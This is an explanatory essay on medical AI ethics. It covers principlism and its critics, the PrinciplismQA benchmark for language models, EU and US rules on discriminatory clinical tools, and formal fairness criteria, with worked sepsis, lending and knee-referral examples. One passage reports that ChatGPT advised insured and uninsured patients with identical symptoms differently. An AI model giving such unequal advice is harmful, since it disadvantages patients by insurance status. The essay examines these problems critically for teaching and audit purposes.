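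Defenders concede that explicability serves the other four principles, but answer that a principle need not be an ultimate moral norm, because Beauchamp and Childress originally presented theirs as mid-level principles on which people with different moral theories could agree. Another objection is that doctors often can't explain their own hunches, so a principle of explicability would condemn much of ordinary medicine. A defender can reply that we can usually trace a doctor's hunch to her training and professional norms, but have no equivalent way to make sense of a model.

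The critics seem to be right that the four principles supply all the reasons for wanting explanations. A separate heading for explanation may still be useful in practice, since people look for what is on their list. Without one, the subject gets split among the four principles. Gorelik and colleagues, for example, put transparency under autonomy and accountability under justice.

### What medicine had that AI developers lacked

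In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt questioned whether borrowing principles from medical ethics would achieve much. By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. He accepted that principlism had greatly influenced medicine but thought this influence depended on conditions that AI development did not meet.

People in medicine share the aim of improving the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first. Employees of an AI company owe such duties mainly to shareholders. When a hospital committee balances two principles, its members at least agree about whom they are trying to help. Mittelstadt argued that without such agreement, balancing principles becomes competitive instead of cooperative.

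Doctors can also draw on a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, emphasised a paternalistic duty to benefit patients. The profession gradually gave more weight to autonomy, often after scandals, and the modern code contains detailed opinions on many practices. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable record of what a good developer does. The codes of the main computing associations are short and theoretical.

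Hospitals have established ways of putting principles into practice, such as ethics committees and institutional policies, so clinicians rarely need to consult the principles directly. Mittelstadt found no method with a similar record in commercial AI development. He also pointed out that wide agreement on a principle does not justify the rules people derive from it. Even if everyone agrees that a risk score should be fair, a developer who takes fairness to mean equal error rates needs a separate argument for that interpretation.

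Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. A computing association can expel an engineer who breaks its code of ethics, but the engineer can carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which one such code had little effect on software engineers' everyday decisions, and a meta-analysis which found that codes affect unethical behaviour only when organisations enforce them and make them part of their culture.

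Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems and studying real commercial systems case by case. He also warned that people might simplify concepts such as fairness just to make them computable.

### Replies, and what has changed since 2019

Some defenders of principles reply that principles not only provide a starting point for rules but also influence how members of a profession think. A doctor who believes in respect for autonomy will check that her patient understands an operation, while one who thinks that doctors know best may only want a signature on the consent form. Similarly, developers who often discuss fairness might notice a bad label that no rule mentions. Mittelstadt's own evidence partly supports this reply, since codes worked when they were part of an organisation's culture, although those organisations also enforced them.

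Gorelik and colleagues make an argument specific to medicine, that regulators can build on the four principles because hospitals already use them. A hospital that buys a sepsis alert has licensed doctors with duties to their patients, and probably an ethics committee. The argument works well for decisions the hospital makes itself, such as where to set the alert's threshold, but less well for the choice of label, which the developer may have made years earlier at a company with no direct duty to the hospital's patients.

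Researchers have also tried to supply the missing methods. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) adapts the assurance case, a structured argument that engineers use to show that something like an aircraft is acceptably safe. The adapted version's main claim is that using a particular system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable, which here means that nobody it affects could reasonably object. Each of the four principles becomes a smaller claim that needs its own evidence, and transparency supports these claims.

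The justice principle requires developers to show that the benefits, remaining risks and any constraints on autonomy are fairly distributed. For the sepsis alert, they would have to say who benefits from earlier treatment and who bears the burden of false alarms. A lower detection rate among patients who need an interpreter would count against a claim of fairness. The method requires written reasons, which others can challenge. However, Porter and colleagues illustrated it with an imaginary robotic taxi service, whereas Mittelstadt had asked for methods proven in real development.

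*From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) sets out a method for applying ethical principles to AI in the defence sector. An ethics board independent of the developers decides how to describe the system's life cycle, works out what the principles require at each stage, and sets criteria for balancing them. These steps correspond to what Beauchamp and Childress call specification and balancing. The board's independence is new, and it partly addresses Mittelstadt's worry about whose interests would prevail.

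The gap in accountability has probably narrowed most. In 2019 Mittelstadt wrote that AI had no unified regulatory framework, and in 2024 the EU adopted one, the AI Act. But the Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them. It does not make AI development a licensed profession or give developers a doctor's duty of loyalty to patients.

Other critics think better enforcement would not be enough. *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that ethics guidance is an inadequate basis for governing AI, which needs "a conception of justice fit for a pluralistic, open society". The people writing AI rules could not have taken one from Beauchamp and Childress, who chose not to adopt a single theory of justice.

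### Testing language models on the principles

The principles have also become the basis of an exam for language models. *PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests 24 models and variants on 3,648 questions about medical ethics. Of these, 2,182 are multiple-choice questions drawn from 350 textbooks, which test whether a model knows the principles. The other 1,466 ask for an open-ended response to a case from the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, which tests whether it can apply them. In one case, either discharging or restraining the patient is clinically defensible, and a good answer has to compare the two.

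Language models helped select the textbook material and used experts' commentaries in the journal to draft a list of points that a good answer to each case should cover. Twelve medical experts, four of them practising physicians, checked and revised the results. A language model grades the open-ended answers, giving one mark for each point covered fully and half a mark for each covered partly. An answer that fully covers two of a case's four points and partly covers a third scores 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%.

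Three experts also graded a sample of 480 answers. The automatic grader's scores agreed with the experts' average slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.71 against 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). This comparison favors the grader a little, because the average of three experts' grades is less erratic than any one expert's.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 77.5%. The table gives the scores by principle for four of the models. MedGemma is a version of Gemma 3 adapted for medicine.

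| Multiple-choice / open-ended score (%) | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 73.6 / 80.9 | 78.0 / 82.1 | 66.6 / 82.4 | 80.0 / 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 / 71.4 | 78.5 / 72.7 | 51.2 / 71.8 | 79.8 / 68.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.6 / 39.3 | 61.5 / 40.6 | 15.4 / 39.2 | 71.1 / 41.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 76.5 / 64.2 | 58.3 / 64.8 | 41.5 / 64.7 | 67.1 / 63.2 |

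In Hong and colleagues' results, models score far lower on beneficence than on the other principles in the multiple-choice questions, but about as well in the open-ended cases, where o3 scores best on beneficence. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that models struggle most with beneficence, especially in practice. Justice is the lowest of the four on the open-ended cases for 13 of the 16 general-purpose models, though only by about three points or less. The scores are probably so close because 58% of the cases involve more than one principle, so the same answer often counts towards several scores.

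The scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and companies have since released much stronger ones. The selection of questions is also puzzling. Hong and colleagues say they removed questions that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly, but they report that every model tested, including those two, got 558 of the remaining multiple-choice questions right.

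A high score for justice would also not show that a model treats patients justly, because the exam tests whether the model mentions the considerations that experts mentioned. A model could write an excellent answer about unequal access to care and still send insured and uninsured patients with the same symptoms to different places, as ChatGPT did in the study that Weiner and colleagues describe. To detect that, researchers would have to vary the patient's details and compare the model's advice.

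### What the law requires

Lawmakers have been clearer about the duty to look for discrimination than about how to measure it. Parchmann and colleagues list what EU law requires of AI systems for diagnostic imaging. Medical device law, which already applies, requires developers to evaluate a system clinically and monitor it on the market. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must also test their data, examine it for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used. The Act does not name a fairness metric. Under its original timetable, these duties apply to AI in medical devices only from August 2027, so as of December 2026 they do not yet apply.

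In the United States, HHS issued the main federal rule in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It prohibited hospitals, insurers and other organisations that receive federal health funding from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. From May 2025 it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A score that predicts spending without using race as an input would fall under the general ban, but organisations would have no specific duty to identify it.

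The American rule did not name a metric either. Organisations on both sides of the Atlantic can therefore largely choose which figures they report, and some figures are misleading. In the invented sepsis example, 50 of 1,000 patients develop the condition, so a system that never sounded an alert would be 95% accurate but miss every septic patient, whether or not they had an interpreter.

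## Equal opportunity as a test of a clinical model

A hospital learns more from comparing the share of sick patients a model finds in each group than from the model's overall accuracy. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made this comparison into a formal test and named it equal opportunity. They also defined a stricter test, equalized odds. Their main example was credit scoring, and researchers later applied both tests to clinical models.

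### Two definitions

The tests use three facts about each person: her group (*A*), whether she really has the condition (*Y* = 1 if she does, 0 if she doesn't), and whether the model flags her (*Ŷ* = 1 or 0). For two groups, 1 and 2, equal opportunity requires that

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = 1) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = 2)

"Pr" stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that". Each side is therefore the probability that the model flags a person given that she is ill and belongs to that group, which is the group's true positive rate. Equalized odds adds a matching equation for people who are not ill:

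Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A* = 1) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A* = 2)

Equal opportunity requires a model to have the same true positive rate in each group, and equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well. The invented sepsis alert fails both tests at its middle threshold, because it catches 24 of the 25 septic patients who do not need an interpreter (96%) and 16 of the 25 who do (64%).

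Equal opportunity places no condition on people with *Y* = 0. In lending, *Y* = 1 means that a person would repay. Hardt and colleagues wanted people who would repay to have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but they required nothing for people who would default. This reasoning suits medicine when a flag brings something good, such as early treatment for sepsis, but not when it brings suspicion. If a model warns doctors that a patient may misuse opioids, the people it flags wrongly have the strongest complaint, but equal opportunity does not protect them because they have *Y* = 0.

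Hardt and colleagues rejected two simpler approaches. One is to hide people's group from the model, which achieves little because other data usually reveal it. The other is demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group. If an illness is more common in one group, even a perfect model fails this test. A model can also pass it by flagging the sick people in one group and the same share of people at random in the other. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset in which kidney failure is more common among Black patients, where equalising the share of patients flagged could mean flagging fewer Black patients.

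A model that makes no mistakes passes both of Hardt and colleagues' tests, but so does a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. For example, a sepsis system that never sounds an alert finds 0% of septic patients in every group, so the groups' rates are equal. Auditors therefore need to report each group's rates as well as the gaps between them.

### Adjusting the thresholds

Developers can satisfy either test without retraining the model. They set a separate threshold for each group, using a sample of people whose scores, groups and outcomes they know.

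Developers can work out each group's true and false positive rates at every possible threshold. To satisfy equal opportunity, they pick a target, such as finding 80% of the people who are ill, and give each group the threshold that reaches it. A higher target brings more false positives, so they compare targets and choose the one whose errors do the least total harm. This comparison requires someone to decide how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm.

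At the sepsis hospital, staff could lower the threshold for patients who need an interpreter until the alert catches 24 of those 25 patients too. (Raising the threshold for everyone else would also satisfy the test, but it would help nobody.)

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because it also requires equal false positive rates. Lowering the threshold for patients who need an interpreter will probably give them more false alarms than other patients get. With one threshold per group, there may be no pair of thresholds that gives both groups the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. In that case, Hardt and colleagues give a group two thresholds. The model flags everyone above the upper threshold and nobody below the lower one, and a weighted coin toss decides for the people in between.

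A doctor would struggle to explain that coin toss to a patient. *Preoperative prediction model for risk of readmission after total joint replacement surgery* describes a model whose developers removed it by replacing each group's two thresholds with a single weighted average, so that each case would get the same prediction every time. This is easier to defend to patients, but it no longer guarantees equal error rates.

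Hardt and colleagues also calculated how much profit a lender would lose by satisfying the tests, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With one threshold for all races, the lender would make 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity would reduce this to 92.8%, equalized odds to 80.2% and demographic parity to 69.8%. They saw an advantage in this loss, because poor prediction then costs the lender, who can pay for better data, rather than the people whom the model predicts badly.

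This argument is weaker in a hospital. A care programme with 160 places cannot admit more people when it lowers the threshold for one group, so it has to raise the threshold for another, and some patients in that group miss out on a place. *Can a 5-to-90-day Mortality Predictor Perform Consistently Across Time* discusses this problem for a model that identifies patients likely to die soon, so that clinicians can help them plan their care. If clinicians have little time for these conversations, equalising the true positive rates may mean that some patients at lower risk get one while others with more urgent needs do not.

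### Results in clinical models

Even so, separate thresholds can work quite well. Mackin, Major and colleagues tried them at NYC Health + Hospitals, New York's public hospital system, in *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*. The largest gaps were between racial and ethnic groups in a model for asthma, and between patients with different insurance in a model for readmission. The researchers wanted to bring every gap below five percentage points while losing less than 10% in accuracy and changing the number of alerts by less than 20%. Adjusting the thresholds achieved all three aims, but reclassifying patients whose scores were close to the threshold did not.

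Separate thresholds for each group help some models more than others, however. In *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, separate thresholds for men and women reduced the gap in error rates by 57% in one model but by only 13% in another. Separate thresholds can also make predictions worse when a group is small. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* reports that performance fell for patients under 30 when they got their own threshold, probably because the threshold fitted chance features of a small sample.

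The sample in the sepsis example is too small to give a precise true positive rate. If an alert catches 16 of 25 patients, the rate for patients like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 fairness metrics and found that researchers rarely report this kind of uncertainty. They consider equal opportunity useful if auditors also report false positive rates. They advise against equalized odds because a single figure that combines the gaps in true and false positive rates is hard to interpret.

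### What a positive result means in each group

As the care-programme example showed, a positive result can be less reliable in one group than in another even when the error rates are equal. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 patients, with 200 ill in group 1 and 100 in group 2. The model satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

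| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patients | 200 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Not ill but flagged | 80 | 90 |
| All flagged | 240 | 170 |
| Positive predictive value | 160/240 = 67% | 80/170 = 47% |

A positive result is right two times out of three in group 1 but less than half the time in group 2. A doctor who knows this has a reason to take a positive result less seriously in a patient from group 2.

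How much better would the model have to be in group 2 to make the flags equally reliable? The earlier formula for positive predictive value (PPV) gives the answer. With *p* for the share of a group that is ill, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, we can rearrange it as

(1 − PPV)/PPV = (FPR × (1 − *p*)) / (TPR × *p*)

Both sides are the ratio of false to true positives. Solving for the false positive rate gives

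FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group 1, this gives a false positive rate of 1/4 × 1/2 × 80% = 10%, as it should. For group 2 to have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate, its false positive rate would have to be 1/9 × 1/2 × 80%, or about 4.4%. The model could wrongly flag only 40 of the 900 healthy people in group 2, instead of 90, and would still have to find 80 of the 100 who are ill. Raising the threshold for group 2 would almost certainly not achieve this, because the model would miss some of those 80. The developers would need better information about group 2, such as fuller records or another blood test.

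Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to show that when prevalence differs, developers can make any two of the three measures equal if they let the third differ. The figures below illustrate this for the two invented groups.

| Equal in both groups | True positive rate (group 1 / group 2) | False positive rate (group 1 / group 2) | Predictive value (group 1 / group 2) |
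| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false positive rates | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% | 67% / 47% |
| True positive rate and predictive value | 80% / 80% | 10% / 4.4% | 67% / 67% |
| False positive rate and predictive value | 40% / 90% | 5% / 5% | 67% / 67% |

The last row uses a lower false positive rate because at 10% the model would have to find 180% of the sick people in group 2. Even at 5%, a sick person in group 2 is more than twice as likely to get help as one in group 1. Few hospitals would choose this disparity, but one that checked only false positives and predictive values would see no difference between the groups.

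Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had objected that its error rates were worse for Black defendants, and its makers replied that its predictive values were equal. Both sets of figures were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal predictive values made some gap in error rates unavoidable.

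### Two impossibility results

Chouldechova showed that if prevalence differs between two groups, a model with the same predictive value in both generally cannot also have the same true and false positive rates in both. The identity behind this result allows an exception that Chouldechova does not mention, in which the model has no false positives in either group. For example, a model that flagged half of the ill people in each group and nobody else would have a true positive rate of 50%, a false positive rate of zero and a predictive value of 100% in both groups.

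Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People who are ill have the same average score in each group.
- People who are not ill have the same average score in each group.

They showed that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal prevalence.

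The proof is short, and the two invented groups can illustrate it. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of ill people in it, because 30% of the patients who score 30% are ill, and likewise at every other score. Let *x* be the average score of people who are not ill and *y* the average score of people who are. If these averages are the same in both groups, then

Group 1: 800*x* + 200*y* = 200

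Group 2: 900*x* + 100*y* = 100

Dividing the first equation by 200 and the second by 100 gives 4*x* + *y* = 1 and 9*x* + *y* = 1. Both can be true only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every healthy person scores 0% and every ill person scores 100%. If both groups had 200 ill people, the two equations would be identical and many other values would satisfy them. A hospital could then meet all three conditions by giving every patient a score of 20%, though these scores wouldn't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

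Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet the conditions, even approximately, only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal across groups. The result also applies to doctors' own risk estimates.

This stronger result also applies to the model that flags half of the ill people and nobody else. Among the people it does not flag, 100 of 900 are ill in group 1 (11%) and 50 of 950 in group 2 (5%), so no single score for unflagged people would be calibrated in both groups. Giving each group its own score would make the averages differ.

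Neither result rules out equal opportunity on its own. The model in the middle row of the table satisfies equal opportunity and has equal predictive values, but its false positive rates are unequal. The conflict arises when people also want the false positive rates to match, as equalized odds requires. Illnesses often vary in frequency by age, sex or ethnicity, so most hospitals will have to give up at least one of these equalities.

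If a hospital equalises predictive values for the model that identifies patients likely to die soon, an alert signals a similar risk in every group. But *Can a 5-to-90-day Mortality Predictor Perform Consistently Across Time* warns that groups with fewer deaths will then get fewer alerts and perhaps fewer care plans. If the hospital equalises true positive rates instead, patients in those groups will get alerts at a lower risk of death, and clinicians may start to ignore or distrust the alerts.

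### Equal opportunity and the fair-opportunity rule

Equal opportunity takes the labels as given and checks only whether patients labeled as having a condition have the same chance of being flagged, whichever group they belong to. It overlaps with Beauchamp and Childress's fair-opportunity rule, which says that undeserved disadvantages should not decide who receives social benefits. For example, a sepsis alert that misses a larger share of septic patients who need an interpreter than of those who don't would violate both. But applying the rule also requires people to judge where a disadvantage came from, so the test alone can't establish that a model follows the rule.

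In Spica's school, a test like equal opportunity would check only that good readers from poor families get good marks as often as good readers from rich ones. It would leave out the poor children who still struggle to read, whom the fair-opportunity rule is meant to help.

Hardt and colleagues knew that their test doesn't show where differences between groups come from. They called it "oblivious" because it uses only predictions, groups and outcomes, and they constructed two cases to illustrate this limit. In the first, a lender's score uses people's financial activity and something like the language they speak at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals their group. In the second, the score uses only wealth, which directly affects whether people repay, and one group has less of it. Scores, groups and repayments follow exactly the same pattern in both cases, so any test that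 uses only those three things must give both lenders the same result.

Most people would say that the first lender is marking applicants down for their group. The second is responding to a real, though perhaps undeserved, difference in wealth. Someone applying the fair-opportunity rule might object to both, but the remedy would depend on the case. The first lender could stop considering applicants' language, while the second could do little about the distribution of wealth.

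The test also takes the amount of illness as given. In the worked example, group 1 has twice as many ill people as group 2. If the reason is damp housing or polluted air, people in group 1 have an undeserved disadvantage before the model scores anyone. A model that finds 80% of the ill people in each group satisfies the test but leaves that disadvantage in place.

Matos and colleagues' advice partly reflects this limit. They suggest that auditors first decide whether the outcomes in the data are an acceptable standard. They recommend measures that do not use the label, such as the share of each group that the model flags, if the outcomes may reflect unequal access to care. But 48 of the 63 metrics they found depend on the label, and the alternatives have the weaknesses that led Hardt and colleagues to reject demographic parity.

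Defenders of equal opportunity can reply that the test was never meant for choosing the label. Hardt and colleagues warned that the recorded outcome may be biased and that passing the test does not prove a model fair. On this view, people should use the fair-opportunity rule to choose a good label and then use the test to check the model against it. This approach is sensible, provided that somebody examines the label.

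### The programme that used cost as a proxy for need

The best-known example of a bad label is the commercial risk score for care programmes. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model predicted each patient's medical costs and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

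Unusually for outsiders, the researchers had the model's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health and costs. They compared Black and white patients with the same score, first on health and then on costs. Both comparisons test calibration rather than equal opportunity.

The model looked fair when the outcome was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the model looked much less fair when the outcome was health. At the score that brought automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Their costs could be similar despite their worse health because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with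 the same number of chronic conditions.

The researchers did not report true positive rates, but an invented example shows how equal opportunity could miss the same problem. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups need the programme. In group 1, 90 of them run up high bills, while in group 2, where people have less access to care, only 50 do. The model flags 80% of the people with high bills in each group and nobody else.

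| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who need the programme | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, people with high bills | 90 | 50 |
| People flagged | 72 | 40 |
| True positive rate with high bills as the label | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate with need as the label | 72% | 40% |

The model passes the equal opportunity test when the label is high bills but clearly fails when the label is need. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the reason for preferring need must come from outside the test. Here it comes from the fair-opportunity rule.

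Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only the label. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
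| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, while the model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. These results are a better guide to what a developer could achieve than the widely quoted rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. That rise comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation relied on the patients' actual illnesses, which nobody can know in advance.

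Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### What followed

Before publishing, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the problem, but the test used existing data and did not measure how many more Black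 patients later got a place.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) write in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* that work on bias in health algorithms has focused on changing models, training methods and thresholds, with few serious attempts to fix the underlying data. Mackin and colleagues took this approach in New York, where their thresholds brought the true positive rates closer together for the recorded outcomes. That is a real gain if those outcomes are sound, but adjusting thresholds cannot correct a bad label such as cost.

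How much this matters depends on the outcome. Chen and colleagues distinguish objective labels, such as survival, from clinicians' judgements, such as disease stage. Hospitals can record deaths fairly reliably whoever the patient is. A count of chronic conditions is a better measure of need than a bill, but it still depends partly on access to care, because patients who don't see a doctor aren't diagnosed.

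## Individual fairness and the rule that like cases be treated alike

Individual fairness compares people in pairs and requires similar outputs for similar people. Equal opportunity compares only the rates for whole groups, so a hospital can satisfy it and still refer one patient for a knee replacement while turning away another whose case is almost identical.

### The inequality

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed the test of treating similar people similarly because they thought that selecting equal shares of two groups was too weak a safeguard. An employer who wanted to exclude a minority could meet the equal-shares rule by interviewing its weakest candidates, then cite their poor results as a reason not to hire from that group. The similar-treatment rule forbids this, because the employer would be passing over strong minority candidates while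 interviewing equally strong candidates from the majority.

The definition uses two measures of distance. The similarity metric, *d*, gives the distance between two people, from 0 if they are alike for the purposes of the task to 1 if they are completely different. The other measure, *D*, gives the distance between the model's outputs for them. A model *M* is individually fair if, for every pair of people *x* and *y*,

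*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities that the model gives person *x*, one for each possible outcome. If the only outcomes are referral and no referral, *D* can be the difference between two people's chances of referral.

Joan and Peter are two invented patients with arthritis of the knee. Doctors grade the damage on an X-ray from 0 to 4 using the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, and both patients have grade 2. Joan reports severe pain and Peter reports mild pain. If the metric uses the grade alone, the distance between them is 0, so they must have the same chance of referral. If the metric also counts pain and the distance is 0.4, their chances may differ by up to 40 percentage points. If Joan's chance is 90%, Peter's must be at least 50%.

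When an outcome is rare, the difference between two people's chances can be small even if one is several times the other. If Joan had a 5% chance of referral and Peter a 1% chance, the difference would be only 0.04, although Joan's chance would be five times Peter's. Dwork and colleagues therefore offer a second version of *D* based on ratios. At a distance of 0.4, this version allows one person's chance of any outcome to be at most about 1.5 times the other's (*e* to the power 0.4), so this model would fail.

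### Choosing a model under the constraint

The inequality only narrows the choice of models. To choose one, the clinic assigns a loss to each possible outcome for each patient, then finds the probabilities with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the inequality for every pair of patients. Both the expected loss and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming, a standard technique, can solve the problem efficiently.

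Suppose that two clinics both want to refer Joan but not Peter. One has plenty of surgeons, and counts failing to refer Joan as a loss of 3 and referring Peter needlessly as a loss of 1. The other is short of surgeons and reverses these figures. Using differences for *D*, the best each can do is:

| Distance between Joan and Peter | Clinic with plenty of surgeons | Clinic short of surgeons |
| --- | --- | --- |
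| 0 | Joan 100%, Peter 100% | Joan 0%, Peter 0% |
| 0.4 | Joan 100%, Peter 60% | Joan 40%, Peter 0% |
| 1 | Joan 100%, Peter 0% | Joan 100%, Peter 0% |

In the middle row, the first clinic could lower both patients' chances by ten percentage points and still satisfy the inequality. That would reduce its loss by 0.1 for Peter but increase it by 0.3 for Joan, so the clinic keeps Joan's chance at 100%.

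At a distance of 0.4, both clinics are individually fair, though Joan is certain of a referral at one and will probably not get one at the other. Dwork and colleagues intended to allow such differences. They wanted the metric to be public and open to challenge, and expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it, while whoever used the model kept their own aims.

Giving a patient a 60% chance of referral means holding a lottery, which doctors would find as hard to explain as the coin toss in equalized odds. The lottery is hard to avoid, because a fixed threshold gives everyone a chance of either 0 or 1. Two patients on either side of the threshold might be only 0.01 apart, but their chances would differ by 1. A care programme that admits the 160th patient on its list and rejects the 161st will therefore usually fail the individual fairness test. The hospital could apply the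 test to patients' scores instead, but that would not address their complaint, which is about who gets a place on the programme.

### Half of the formal principle

When the distance between two people is 0, the inequality requires equal outputs, which is the first half of the formal principle of justice, that equals should be treated equally. The metric serves as a material principle, since it determines which properties count and how much. A hospital that gave transplants only to left-handed patients would satisfy the inequality if its metric put left-handed and right-handed people at a distance of 1. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) argues more generally that individual fairness is a very weak test under some choices of features and metric.

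The inequality omits the second half of the formal principle, that unequals be treated unequally. It limits how differently a model may treat two people but never requires different treatment, so a model that gives everyone the same output always satisfies it.

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) uses this gap to argue that individual fairness cannot be the definition of fairness. A college admissions system that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but applicants who would have done well can rightly complain. A system that raises everyone's risk score by an equal and unjustified amount has the same problem. In a clinic, a model that never referred anyone with arthritis would satisfy individual fairness, and Joan's complaint would be a matter of non-comparative justice because it would not depend on how the clinic treated Peter.

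One reply is that rejecting everyone is unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher answers that nobody would correct a rejected applicant who called it unfair, and that a definition of fairness that allowed it would be less useful to people trying to make models more ethical. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, hold that notions of fairness should be based on comparisons, which supports the original reply. The disagreement is largely about the word "unfair". Whatever we call Joan's complaint, the hospital needs a standard other than individual fairness to detect it, such as Beauchamp and Childress's decent minimum.

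### Is the rule empty?

In 1982 the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that the rule "treat likes alike" has no content of its own. The rule would apply to nobody if "likes" meant people who are alike in every respect, and it would require the same treatment for everyone if "likes" meant people who are alike in any respect. It must therefore mean that people who are alike in a morally relevant respect should be treated alike, and we need a moral standard to know which respects are relevant. But that standard already determines how to treat each person. If a clinic should refer patients with severe pain, it should refer Joan because her pain is severe, and comparing her with anyone else adds nothing. Westen concluded that talk of equality is superfluous, and harmful because it confuses people.

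Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, replied that rules are empty in the same sense. The US Constitution protects freedom of speech, but the words alone don't establish whether that covers hanging the governor in effigy. To apply the rule, judges have to ask whether the act is more like making a critical speech or more like an assault. The clinic's standard has the same problem. If a woman reports moderate pain while taking strong painkillers, staff may have to compare her with earlier patients to decide whether her pain counts as severe. Burton objected that Westen's method would require lawyers to give up rules as well as equality.

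Fleisher criticizes individual fairness with a version of Westen's argument. Suppose one university's model prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another university's model adds points to Black applicants' test scores to compensate for less access to test preparation. Each model treats similar applicants similarly under a suitable metric. We need a prior view of what is fair to tell which use of race is acceptable, so individual fairness cannot supply that view.

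This is right, but Westen's stronger charge, that the rule is superfluous, does not apply here, because his moral standard determines what should happen to each person and a metric alone does not. A clinic that knows only that Joan and Peter are 0.4 apart does not know what to do with either of them. It needs the inequality to rule out giving Joan a 90% chance and Peter a 30% chance. Fleisher accepts something similar, and considers it a promising defence that the metric gathers many separate judgements about fairness so that people can check a model against all of them.

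### Turning values into distances

Fleisher also doubts that people can always express those judgements as numbers. Suppose a surgeon has one free slot. Joan's pain keeps her awake. Ruth's pain is milder, but she can no longer lift her disabled son. A committee cannot decide who has the stronger claim. It then learns that Ruth's operation is slightly more likely to succeed than it had thought, and still cannot decide.

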